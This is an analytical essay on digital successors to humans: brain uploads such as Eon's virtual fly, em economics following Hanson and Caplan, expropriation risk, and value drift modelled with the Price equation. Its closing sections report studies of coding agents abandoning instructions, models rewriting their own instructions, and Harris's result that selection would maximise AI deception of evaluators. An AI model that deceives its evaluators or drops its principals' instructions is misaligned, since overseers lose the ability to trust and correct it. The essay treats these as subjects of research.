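On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the start-up Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the upload. Shiu's earlier model, which had no body, got the same score, so the figure probably does not measure how well the virtual fly behaves.

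A technical account published two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. In the demonstration, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean off imaginary dust, and then eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons and updates the brain model. It then reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands to the body, of which real flies have more than a thousand. The commands go to separate controllers that the virtual body's developers had already trained to imitate a walking fly. The company acknowledges that hunger, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing.

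The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that controllers like these can make almost any signal look like walking. It also asked whether the model carries the memories or synaptic strengths of an individual fly, and argued that if it doesn't, it is a generic model and not an upload.

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) shows that a convincing walk is hardly any evidence of a faithful emulation. Brunton and colleagues connected a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The hybrid walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues believe that randomly connected neurons would have worked just as well, because all the learning took place in the translator.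 This does not prove that Eon's brain model is wrong, and its feeding and grooming circuits have independent support.

The release of the male fly map led to another wave of demonstrations in September. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* describes programmers using the map to play *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The new map may still help because it includes the nerve cord, which a future model could use to generate leg movements itself.

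### Engineered humans and the length of a generation

Embryo selection is already on sale. A clinic fertilises several eggs, a company reads each embryo's DNA and estimates its chances of various diseases, and the parents decide which embryo to implant. Orchid and Nucleus Genomics sell such tests in the United States. Herasight, which began offering its service publicly in 2025, also predicts intelligence. Parents can only choose among children they might have had anyway, so selection is unlikely to produce anyone far beyond the present human range.

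Heritable gene editing could in principle go further, because it changes DNA in ways that a child will pass on. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Intelligence would be much harder to engineer, because it depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and each additional edit increases the risk of damage.

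Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, two American companies founded in 2025, are researching embryo editing and present it as a way to prevent inherited disease. The law is a serious obstacle. British law forbids clinics to implant edited embryos, and many other countries have similar bans. Since 2015, the US Congress has repeatedly used budget legislation to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would create gene-edited babies. A company could look for a more permissive country, but it would still have to wait for the children to grow up.

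Suppose that one in every hundred babies born worldwide from 2030 were engineered. With about 130 million births a year, there would be some 39 million engineered people by 2060, or about half a per cent of humanity, all aged thirty or younger. Their designers would have had time to see one generation reach adulthood and perhaps begin improving the next.

Software has no such delay. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each simulated mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, an emulation of a whole human brain would take up 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, and a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second could copy it in roughly four to seven hours. Human neurons might need ten times as much memory, but copying would still take days.

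### What experts forecast in 2025

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about digital minds in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those that could fare well or badly to at least roughly the same degree as a typical human. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise.

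The median participant thought there was a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 per cent chance that someone will eventually create one. The median estimate was 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Many participants lowered their estimates for later dates because a catastrophe might happen first.

Participants rated brain simulations the most likely of the systems to be capable of experience in principle, with a median of 88 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for machine learning systems such as today's chatbots. But when Caviola and Saad asked which would come first, machine learning had a median of 50 per cent and brain simulation 15 per cent. The median chance that there would never be any digital minds was 20 per cent. To explain their answers, participants cited investment in machine learning and the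 failure of earlier brain-simulation projects to meet their goals.

These figures come mostly from people who already take the subject seriously, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge. The seven professional forecasters gave a median probability of 15 per cent for digital minds by 2040, compared with about 50 per cent among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI specialists. Seven forecasters are too few to settle the matter, but the gap is a reason to treat the overall median with caution.

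A system could take over most human work without feeling anything, so the survey's question about digital minds is separate from the question of displacement. Participants gave a median probability of 27.5 per cent that digital minds would arrive before AI that matches humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. Humans could therefore lose their jobs, or even their power, years before the first digital mind existed.

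### Hanson's premise and the arrival of AI

In 1994, Robin Hanson asked what would happen if uploads arrived before human-level AI. That order seemed reasonable at the time. Copying a brain might require understanding only its parts, whereas designing a mind from scratch seemed to require understanding how the whole mind worked. Machine learning has since weakened this contrast, because engineers can train a capable AI system without knowing how it produces its answers. Neuroscientists still lack much of the knowledge about the brain's parts that uploading would require.

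Hanson's premise that uploads would come before advanced AI now looks very unlikely to come true. AI agents already do skilled work for pay, while the most complete brain emulations struggle to do what an insect does. Uploads might still come first if governments halted advanced machine learning for long enough, and one consideration raised in the survey was that they probably could not come first otherwise. AI could also speed up brain emulation, as it has already sped up the tracing of neurons, but uploads would then enter an economy where AI systems were already doing much of the work.

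Hanson's essay is about what would follow if uploads came first, but parts of it could hold even if they don't. His argument that cheap copying drives down wages needs workers who cost little to duplicate, whether or not they began as human brains. AI systems currently fit this description better than uploads do. They are expensive to train but cheap to copy. They can also write much faster than a person, whereas the human-scale brain simulations built so far run far slower than real brains.

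The reassurance that successors would inherit a person's values applies to uploads but not to AI systems. An upload of a devoted mother should still love her children on its first day. An AI system trained on millions of people's writing may learn a great deal about such love, and may even act on it, but it does not continue any particular mother's attachments. Its developers have to instil the values they want and then find out whether they succeeded.

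Uploads could also fail to inherit these values if the emulation were incomplete. Hunger, arousal and learning help determine what an animal wants, and Eon Systems says its virtual fly lacks all three. An upload with similar gaps might remember its children but not care about them.

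## Economic competition between humans and minds that can be copied

Each human contract lawyer takes years to train, but if the lawyer is software, another copy costs no more than the computer it runs on. Robin Hanson's forecast that uploads would bring falling wages and rising wealth rests on this difference. Whether humans could live well in such an economy depends mostly on what they own and whether they can keep it.

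### How a few willing uploads could fill a trade

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't much mind whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, so the copy will have to start from scratch. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are far enough above that minimum, the copy can start life owing the cost of its own hardware and pay off the debt.

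Suppose, using invented numbers, that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, an upload's hardware and electricity cost $5,000 a year, and an upload called Ana would accept having $1,000 a year left over. Ana will keep making copies as long as lawyers earn more than $6,000. Each new lawyer pushes earnings down slightly, and every copy faces the same choice. Ben, another upload, wants at least $40,000 and stops copying himself when earnings fall to that level, but Ana's copies continue. Earnings end up near $6,000, which would not pay a human lawyer's rent in most rich countries. There are then more contract lawyers than before, but many are copies of Ana, and most of the humans have left the profession.

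The uploads who accept the lowest pay therefore set the wage, no matter how many others refuse it. Hanson's argument holds as long as there are too many willing uploads for them to agree to keep wages high. He expects some families of copies to limit their numbers so they can charge enough to recover their training costs, much as software companies charge more than it costs to copy a program. Competition from other families would limit how much they could charge.

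A trade that no upload has learned is protected only for a while. If it pays more than the minimum an upload needs plus the cost of learning the work, someone can lend a copy the money to learn it. Hanson expected delays because workers learn most jobs by watching their colleagues. He also thought early uploads with clumsy bodies would threaten programmers sooner than janitors.

Human wages would fall whether the uploads were free or enslaved. In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson says that supply and demand set the price of labour but do not determine who owns the labourer. If a company owned Ana and ignored her wishes, it could profitably copy her until a copy's earnings fell to the $5,000 running cost, which would be even worse for her human competitors. The developer of an AI system can make the same calculation without asking whether the system would accept the wage.

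### Why wages can fall while wealth rises

A standard economic formula shows how both can happen at once. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses it to analyse artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human work. Total output is Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, where L is the number of workers, K is the amount of capital, such as machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. The wage is the extra output from one more worker, which is a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. When a is less than 1, each additional worker lowers the wage.

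Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, and copying multiplies the number of workers by 1,000 while capital stays the same. Output and the earnings of each machine both rise 63-fold, so factory owners become far richer. The wage falls to about 6 per cent of its old level, which leaves people who have only their skills to sell far poorer.

In practice, investors would respond to such returns by building more machines. If capital also grew 1,000-fold, the wage in the formula would return to its old level. New machinery has often raised wages in this way because nobody could quickly produce more workers. But if workers can be copied, it would again be worthwhile to make more copies of Ana once new machinery pushed lawyers' earnings above $6,000.

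Uploads would also be unusually close substitutes for humans. Machines and people have worked well together partly because they are good at different things. In an interview with Klein (2016), *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, Hanson accepts that two very different kinds of worker can each keep many jobs. But an upload has a human's abilities, so if it is much better value in some jobs, it will probably be better value in nearly all of them.

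### Whether some human jobs would last

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is less bleak about wages in a world with AGI. It distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for continued growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. In Fortune's (2026) account of the paper, most people's work isn't important enough to be worth replacing. A worker's wage approaches what the computing power needed to replace them could earn in its best other use. If replacing a hairdresser would tie up computers that could earn $80,000 a year in fusion research, the hairdresser can charge almost that much.

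Hanson and Restrepo more or less agree that a worker's wage depends on the cost of the computing power that would do the same job. Restrepo's hairdresser does well only if this computing power remains scarce and has better uses. Hanson expects factories to keep producing hardware until it is cheap, which would bring the hairdresser's wage down too. Even in Restrepo's account, labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Human workers could live decently, but economic output would hardly fall if they all stopped working.

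The economist Tyler Cowen expects the rich to go on hiring people as therapists, coaches and personal servants. *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading guide to part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes this prediction as an alternative to Bostrom's view that human wages would fall to around the price of a machine substitute. Cowen is probably right that some customers will always want a human. But most of those customers would presumably be human themselves and would need money to pay for the service, so such jobs would redistribute human wealth but couldn't replace it once it was lost.

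### The forecast in *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expanded his essay into a detailed picture of a society of uploads, or ems. He estimates that almost all wages would be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time engineers had scanned 1,000 humans to make competing ems and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Copies of about a thousand people would earn most of the wages. Exceptional talent would bring almost no extra pay, because a brilliant worker costs no more to copy than a mediocre one. In a passage reproduced on Econlib, he predicts that ems would employ more lawyers and fewer janitors than humans do, because lawyers would no longer be expensive.

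According to Hanson's introduction to the book, a typical em would run at around a thousand times human speed, and the em economy might double every month or so. The era might last only a year or two, but the ems would experience it as several thousand years. Humans would live far from the em cities, mostly in comfortable retirement.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, disputed the growth estimate in a 2016 review on Econlib. Hanson bases the estimate partly on how fast existing machines could reproduce themselves, and partly on the size of the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. Caplan thinks zoning laws, shortages of natural resources and other bottlenecks would prevent such growth, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. Hanson answered that similar doubts could have ruled out the earlier jumps.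 But two jumps are very little to extrapolate from, so the growth estimate deserves much less confidence than the argument about wages, which doesn't depend on it.

The growth rate matters greatly to people with small savings. If the economy doubled every month, $1,000 in a fund that kept pace with it would become about $4 million in a year, and almost anyone with a pension would be safe. If the economy grew by 6 per cent a year, the same saver would have $1,060 after a year and might have lost their job. A shortage of computers would slow growth and copying, which would give people time to adjust. Workers would fare worst if copies were cheap but some other bottleneck, such as land or planning permission, held back growth.

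### Why space would not provide enough

A freely copying population can grow exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, so it could eventually outgrow even the resources collected from other planets and stars. Bostrom argues that even if people colonised the universe in every direction at the speed of light, their resources would increase only polynomially, in proportion to a fixed power of the time elapsed.

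After 1,000 years, such colonists would have reached everything within 1,000 light years. After another 1,000 years, they would have reached everything within 2,000 light years, a region eight times as large. A population that doubled once a century would grow 1,024-fold in that second millennium. In each later millennium, resources would grow by a smaller factor, while the population would again multiply by 1,024.

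Better technology could support more minds on the same resources, though physics presumably limits how many. The resources within reach of Earth could support many doublings of the population, so the argument does not show that poverty would come soon. It also assumes that nothing restrains copying. Bostrom warns that a welfare programme that guaranteed every upload a minimum income while allowing unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt. If parents had to pay for their copies themselves, as *Superintelligence 17* suggests, a prudent family could stay rich while others became poor by making too many copies.

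### Humans as owners

Humans would own everything at the start of this economy, including the land, the power stations and the companies that make computers. An em living near subsistence would pay nearly all its wages to the owners of such things. Hanson argued in 1994 that most people who stayed biological could therefore stop working and still get richer, as long as they held shares in the right assets. He told them to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage", whose share of wealth and population would keep falling.

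In his review, Caplan argues that humans in Hanson's future would not be marginal, because although outnumbered they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". He says nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalised if they owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's assets, even if none of them ever ran a company. In a follow-up post on Econlib, he asks whether anyone should feel sorry for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't assemble cars themselves.

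In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that he was using the language of people who had complained to him that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action. He agrees that humans could own most of the em world "for a while" and decide how to spend its spare resources. The two economists seem to disagree more about how long human wealth would last than about what would happen to it.

Caplan's shareholder comparison is more convincing about wealth than about control. In the comments under the review, Hanson points out how little control shareholders have over public companies today. The difference in speed would leave human owners with even less. If an owner took a weekend to think over a proposal, a manager running at a thousand times human speed would experience a wait of more than five years.

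Caplan has another reason to expect humans to stay in charge. He thinks ems would begin as slaves, because few people would regard them as human and humans would choose which brains to copy and the circumstances in which the copies woke up. Hanson writes in *Caplan Debate Status* that he read up on the economics of slavery and found no rationale for the claim that all ems would be slaves. Even if Caplan is right about the first ems, human control would have to survive about a thousand years of em history for each human year.

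### What human owners would need

Caplan summarised the outcome as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon thought that growing populations bring growing plenty, whereas Thomas Malthus thought they keep workers poor. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* replies that the plenty would go to capital and the poverty to labour. This is more accurate, because a human who owned nothing would have to pay for food and a home while competing for work with Ana, who needs neither. Humans could together own 90 per cent of the world even if most of them owned none of it.

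So the comfortable outcome requires widespread ownership. Hanson's 1994 essay suggests that workers could sell fractions of their future wages to buy shares in mutual funds. They would have to do this early, because once investors expected uploads, a share in a translator's future earnings would be almost worthless. Hanson also worried that tax laws encourage people to put too much of their wealth into houses, and that those who failed to diversify would later ask politicians to fix their mistake. In the interview with Klein, he says that everyone should have assets or insurance to cover their needs. *Superintelligence 17* mentions that a government could also give each citizen a portfolio of shares at eighteen and temporarily ban them from selling it.

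Human owners would also need to limit their spending. If their investments returned 12 per cent a period and they spent 13 per cent of their capital each period, they would have about 37 per cent of it left after 100 periods, even if nobody stole anything. Fast growth would make restraint easier. The em economy might fit a thousand years of work into one calendar year, while humans would still need only a year's food, so returns would be high compared with human living costs.

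Finally, the law would have to keep protecting human property. Hanson is hopeful mainly because societies today don't kill their retirees and take their savings, partly because doing so would endanger institutions that everyone relies on and partly because people have personal ties to the old. Ems would eventually retire too, and would want the same protection. In 1994 he also argued that short people don't rise up and kill tall people because they have close friends who are tall and because another group, such as blonds, might be attacked next.

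Caplan doubts that such protection would last. He says that if each generation of ems had just a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance in a single human year would be about 40 per cent. That figure requires roughly a hundred generations a year. Ems running at a thousand times human speed, with a new generation every twenty-five subjective years, would go through forty, and the chance would be about 18 per cent. That is still alarming, but Caplan chose the 0.5 per cent only for illustration, and a legal system that had already lasted fifty generations might be safer than a new one. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. Caplan himself expects that the danger would never arise, because humans would choose such docile people to copy.

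Hanson's two accounts of this future also conflict. In 1994 he observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and advised against banishing uploads to space, the seas or "the attic". In *The Age of Em*, humans live far from the em cities, and few ems there could keep a human friend. A typical em thinks so much faster than a human that a one-minute phone call to one would last nearly seventeen hours for the em. Some ems could slow down for the call, but their colleagues would carry on working without them. By Hanson's 1994 reasoning, this separation would make violence between humans and ems more likely.

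### How a falling share could become a falling standard of living

Suppose humans and successors each start with half of all capital. Human capital grows by 10 per cent a period and successor capital by 12 per cent, perhaps because humans spend slightly more of their income. After 100 periods, humans are about 13,800 times as rich as they were, but own about 14 per cent of all capital. If the human population has not changed, humans have been outcompeted only in the milder of Bostrom's two senses, in which their share shrinks.

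This is good news if prices stay the same, but some things, such as land, are in fixed supply. If both groups spend the same fraction of their wealth on renting land, humans will get a share of the land equal to their share of the wealth.

| Periods | Human wealth compared with the start | Human share of all wealth | Land humans can rent compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same | 50% | 100% |
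| 10 | 2.6 times | 46% | 91% |
| 50 | 117 times | 29% | 58% |
| 100 | 13,800 times | 14% | 28% |
| 200 | 190 million times | 3% | 5% |

These humans can afford more and more of anything that factories can produce more of, but less and less land. They could spend more of their wealth on rent, but that would leave less to invest, and their share would fall faster. Energy could become scarce in the same way, and food needs both land and energy. If successors outbid humans for farmland and cover it with solar panels and computers, humans could starve while owning more than any billionaire does today. Hanson lists rents among the outside changes most likely to affect humans in the em era, along with wages, interest rates, wars and a flood of new products.

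People who already owned their land would be much safer. They wouldn't have to bid against anyone for it, and it would become more valuable as successors grew richer. But their security would depend on the law, including how it taxed land.

Expropriation could turn a relative loss into an absolute one much more suddenly, but successors would gain proportionally less from it over time. After 100 periods, successors own about six times as much as humans. Taking everything humans have would increase successor wealth by about 16 per cent, little more than one period of growth adds. After 200 periods, it would add less than 3 per cent. If expropriation risked damaging the institutions that successors rely on, they would have less and less reason to attempt it. But humans would also be less and less able to resist, and they might still own something that successors particularly wanted, such as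 land beside a power station.

### Labour and the values that direct it

Consider a widow who has never been able to garden and hires a gardener to look after an oak she loves, which her husband planted. The gardener supplies the labour, and the widow's values direct it. If a machine can do the job better for less, the gardener loses an income, but neither the oak nor the widow's love of it suffers. In the same way, humans could become useless as workers while the world's labour continued to serve human purposes.

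Most people today pursue what they value partly through their labour, because they work to support themselves and the people they love. If uploads or AI systems earned money for human owners, the owners could spend it on whatever mattered to them. People might then still be able to advance their values even if their labour could not compete. This would require workers who reliably did what the owners wanted. Good wages might persuade an upload to do so, but developers would have to train an AI system to do it, and they do not yet know how to do that reliably.

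Even if workers were perfectly obedient, people with some values would accumulate wealth faster than people with others. The widow and a neighbour might own equally good machines, but if he reinvests everything while she spends 2 per cent of her capital each period on her oak, his wealth will grow faster than hers, just as the successors' did. Her oak can still flourish as long as she can afford the land under it.

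A poorer man on the same street might love his own tree just as much. Until now he has paid for its care out of his wages. Once nobody will pay for his work, he will need savings, a share of someone else's wealth, or a vote that can secure him such a share.

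## How values change from one generation of successors to the next

The widow can pay for her oak's care while she lives, but after that its fate depends on what her heirs want. Suppose her grandson inherits the garden and fells the tree. She would probably have agreed with him if he did it because rot had hollowed the trunk and it could fall on the children next door. She would not have agreed if he wanted a bigger terrace and had never cared about the tree, an indifference that would be a small case of value drift.

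### Drift and moral learning

In his 1994 essay, Hanson used "values" to mean all preferences, desires and moral convictions. A change in values, in this broad sense, is moral learning if earlier members of the lineage would endorse it once they knew the relevant facts, had heard the best arguments and had taken time to think, and drift if they would still reject it. Some changes in behaviour are neither, because they come from new factual beliefs rather than new values. For example, villagers who stop hanging people for cursing cows, because they have learned that curses don't work, may care about their cows as much as before.

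It is much harder to say how a past society would judge ours. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases a debate about this between Hanson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Hanson says people in the ancient world would object that we have abandoned their gods, talk back to our elders, neglect our family lineages, and put romance ahead of duty to our families. Mowshowitz thinks most of them would change their minds. Much ancient worship was a kind of bargain, so a Greek who learned that Apollo had nothing to offer would see no reason to keep sacrificing to him. Hanson answers that people did not hold their attitudes to marriage, war and death for such practical reasons.

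Slavery is a harder case. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a traditional view that someone could explain to Aristotle why he was wrong, and he would agree. On this view, abolition was moral learning, and Aristotle would have made a mistake by his own standards if he had prevented it. Hanson thinks arguments have rarely done much to change values, and that people mostly go along with changes in the world around them. But even if economic change ended slavery, Aristotle might still have endorsed abolition after thinking it through, so the cause of a change in values doesn't settle whether it was drift.

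We can't ask Aristotle whether he would reject slavery on reflection, and his answer might depend on how he reflected. He might well come to abhor slavery after ten years in a modern city with modern friends, but a modern visitor might also come to accept it after ten years among Athenian slaveholders. If living in a society can convert people in either direction, such a conversion is poor evidence that they have learned anything. Giving Aristotle only facts and arguments would be a fairer test, but they would be much less certain to persuade him.

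Our own approval of a change in values is weak evidence that the change was good. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson observes that the winners of fights over values later describe the change as good, and he asks how far to trust their account. Carlsmith points out that nearly everyone is glad to have been created with the values they have. If we accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered.

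Whether values have drifted also depends on how broadly one describes them. In a conversation with the AI researcher Katja Grace, Hanson imagines someone who wouldn't mind if a particular song disappeared as long as people still liked hip-hop, or if hip-hop disappeared as long as people still liked music, or even if music disappeared as long as people enjoyed something equally difficult and expressive. He sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replies that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value. She is right, but this requires people to know what they value, and many have never had to decide whether they care about hip-hop in particular or music in general.

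### Five routes of change

| Route | Human children | Uploads | Trained AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among variants | Slow, since a generation takes decades | Fast, since copies can start work at once | Fast, since developers and customers quickly drop models they dislike |
| Copying error | Large, since children mix two parents' genes and learn imperfectly from both | Tiny between copies, but perhaps large when technicians first scan a brain | None when someone copies a file, but perhaps large when developers train a new model |
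| Experience and social influence | Strong, especially in childhood | Like an adult's, but possibly over centuries | Often lost when a session ends, unless developers train on it |
| Deliberate self-modification | Mostly education, habit and drugs | Direct editing of the emulation, once someone understands it well enough | Rewriting their own instructions, and eventually their own networks |
| Design by others | Upbringing, schooling and embryo selection | Choice of whom to copy, and possibly editing | The main route, since developers decide what training rewards |

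Among possible successors, only AI systems can be measured so far, because uploads don't exist yet. Developers already appear to have shifted these systems' priorities from one version to the next. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compares older and newer versions of models in six families. Relative to other values, autonomy lost weight in five families and honesty in four, while equity gained weight in five and safety in four. The developers compete with one another, and their models share neither architecture nor training data, so the similar shifts may reflect pressures that all the developers face. Because these are relative priorities, a model that gives honesty less weight than its predecessor did will not necessarily lie more often.

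Customers are one source of pressure on the values of AI systems. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), users' demands determine which systems survive, so the systems acquire preferences from people and have no inherent values. Developers also change values deliberately. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that the values of successive GPT, Qwen and Llama models cluster more and more tightly, and that alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after its initial training, shifts those clusters. Whether such a change is drift depends on whose endorsement counts, because the developers may have wanted a change that the older model, if it had views on the matter, would have objected to.

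Experience can also change how a system behaves. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested programming agents with instructions that conflicted with other values. The agents readily abandoned instructions that opposed security or privacy, but mostly followed instructions that favoured them. They tended to break more instructions as a session went on, particularly under pressure. Most of these changes brought their behaviour closer to values the models already held strongly, so experience weakened their adherence to instructions more than it changed their underlying values. However, one of the three models, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from privacy.

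A change in values that looks like the effect of experience may be a copying error. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models play people whose values come from a large international survey. Under a strict criterion, only 1.9 per cent of the people played by GPT-4o moved away from the position they had taken in their first two conversations. But across the models, many of the people with moderate values ended up with values that differed from their survey profiles. The models had apparently failed to reproduce those values from the beginning. Similarly, an upload that seemed callous after a year of hard work might have been callous since the scan.

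Deliberate self-modification might seem safer, because whoever makes the change starts with the old values. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports mildly encouraging results from 54 runs in which language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. Three values appeared in every model, while others appeared only in particular models. Acknowledging uncertainty, for example, was common in the Claude models and GPT-5.1 but nearly absent from GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini. Gemini kept changing its persona and never settled on a distinctive set of values. The models edited only their instructions, which is a much milder change than editing the network that interprets them.

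Small changes can also add up to something that nobody would have chosen at the start. For example, an upload might reduce her concern for strangers by 5 per cent a year so that she can concentrate on her work. After fifty years she would have less than 8 per cent of that concern left. She would have approved every reduction, but her original self might be horrified by the result.

### The Price equation

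A population's values can change a great deal even if no individual's do. The scientist George Price devised an equation that separates these two kinds of change. The biologist Andy Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it in a form that, with slightly simpler notation, is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

Here z is how much of some trait a parent has, and Δz̄ is the change in the average of z from the parents' generation to the offspring's. The relative fitness w is how much a parent contributes to the next generation compared with the average parent, so a parent with a w of 2 contributes twice the average. Δz is the change in z from a parent to its own offspring.

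Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, is the selection term. It is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. E(w·Δz), the transmission term, averages the differences between parents and their offspring, giving more weight to parents who leave more offspring. Copying errors, experience, self-modification and redesign belong in the transmission term because they make offspring differ from their parents. If a designer only chooses which existing variants to copy, the effect belongs in the selection term.

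Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity, true by definition, and so predicts nothing by itself. Forecasting how an upload population would change requires knowing which uploads make the most copies and how faithfully the copies keep their values.

Suppose there are 10,000 uploads and 1 per cent of them will accept very low wages. These uploads can always find work, so their number doubles every period, while the number of other uploads grows by half. Every copy has the same attitude to wages as its original.

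| Period | Willing uploads | Other uploads | Willing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 8 | 25,600 | 254,000 | 9% |
| 16 | 6.55 million | 6.50 million | 50% |
| 24 | 1.68 billion | 167 million | 91% |
| 32 | 429 billion | 4.27 billion | 99% |

The ratio of willing to reluctant uploads rises by a third each period, so the willing reach parity after about 16 periods and make up 99 per cent of uploads after about 32. By then there are also over 400,000 times as many reluctant uploads as at the start, and no upload has changed its mind. Someone who surveyed attitudes at the beginning and end might think that almost everyone had been persuaded to work for less.

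If z is 1 for each willing upload and 0 for every other upload, the average z in the Price equation is the willing share. The transmission term is zero throughout. The selection term adds a third of a percentage point in the first period, when few uploads are willing, and 7 points in the period after parity. By the end it adds only about a quarter of a point, because hardly any reluctant uploads remain and selection has used up most of the variation it needs.

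If 10 per cent of the willing uploads and their copies became fed up each period and started demanding normal wages, the willing share would level off at 60 per cent, where selection adds 6.7 percentage points each period and transmission removes the same amount. If 25 per cent became fed up each period, the willing uploads would never take over, despite their faster copying.

Human families often lose members in this way. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that averaged nine children per family for a century. If seven of a couple's nine children left the group, the couple would still replace themselves as long as the other two stayed and had families. Groups with smaller families can lose far fewer children before they start to shrink.

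### Hanson's account of upload values

In his 1994 essay, Hanson argues that selection has had little time to adjust human values to modern life, because a few centuries is only about a dozen generations and the world now changes in less time than that. Uploads would multiply much faster than people do, and each copy would begin with its original's values almost intact. Selection among them would therefore be strong, and he expects the most numerous uploads to have the values of the few early ones who were willing to work for the lowest wages.

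Lenders would speed this up. An investor who pays for a copy wants the money back, and the safest borrower is a capable upload who will take any job, work for little and adapt to almost anything. Hanson therefore expects investors to seek out people with "the most extreme and pliable values". Investors could fund only willing uploads from the outset, rather than wait 32 periods for them to take over. Choosing pliable people also makes the transmission term more important, because a pliable upload's copies might come to want whatever their circumstances rewarded, whereas a stubborn upload's copies would keep its values through a century of dull work.

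Hanson expects the fear of a copy's deletion to fade in a similar way. Suppose two families of ten copies each have the chance to start ten risky businesses, one per copy. Nine will fail, and the copies running them will lose their hardware and be deleted, but the tenth will earn enough to pay for thirty new copies. The first family declines because it can't bear nine deaths. The second accepts because it regards deletion as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since each copy loses only what has happened since it was made. The second family soon has at least thirty members. Its attitude would spread whether or not it was right about what deletion means for the copy.

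Hanson thinks the desire for children would be the hardest value to change, because it is deeply ingrained. Early uploading technology probably couldn't create a baby's brain or model how a child's brain develops. Even if it could, raising a child would cost far more than copying an adult who already had a profession. If the expense meant that the number of would-be parents grew by half each period while the rest of the population doubled, their share of the population would fall from 99 per cent to 1 per cent in about 32 periods, even though many of them might love their children no less than parents do today.

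He expects that, in the long run, selection would favour whatever values earned a family of copies the best return on its investments, even if they left little room for leisure. Uploads who copied themselves simply because they liked having lots of copies would become numerous at first, but they would spend too much on copying and eventually lose wealth and shrink in number.

Much of this follows if copying is unrestricted and lenders may choose freely, but how far values would move is less clear. Selection can spread only values that some upload already has. Hanson says that after the initial takeover, further evolution would depend on how much people change with age or under extreme conditions. He says someone could speed this up with drugs or even torture, restarting from the same saved mind after each attempt. He doesn't advocate such experiments and suspects they would be unnecessary,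 because ordinary human values are varied and flexible enough. He also expects a copy in a family of a million to try hard to differ from the rest, which would give selection new variation.

### AI systems that design their successors

Biological mutations are small and random, but an AI system might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) models such systems as an endlessly branching tree in which each program designs the next ones. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans decide to give its descendants.

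In this model, average fitness doesn't have to rise, because a successful program may design poor successors. In the long run, success depends on how fast a program's whole line of descendants grows. A program that gets ten times the usual computing power this year could lose to one that gets less but whose descendants keep improving.

Harris also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing an exact copy of itself that goes on copying itself for ever. Average fitness then approaches the highest level that any program can reach. This would be good news if fitness measured only usefulness, but programs might also gain computing power by deceiving the people who evaluate them. Harris proves that if usefulness and deception add to fitness separately and pass to successors independently, selection would push both to their maximum.

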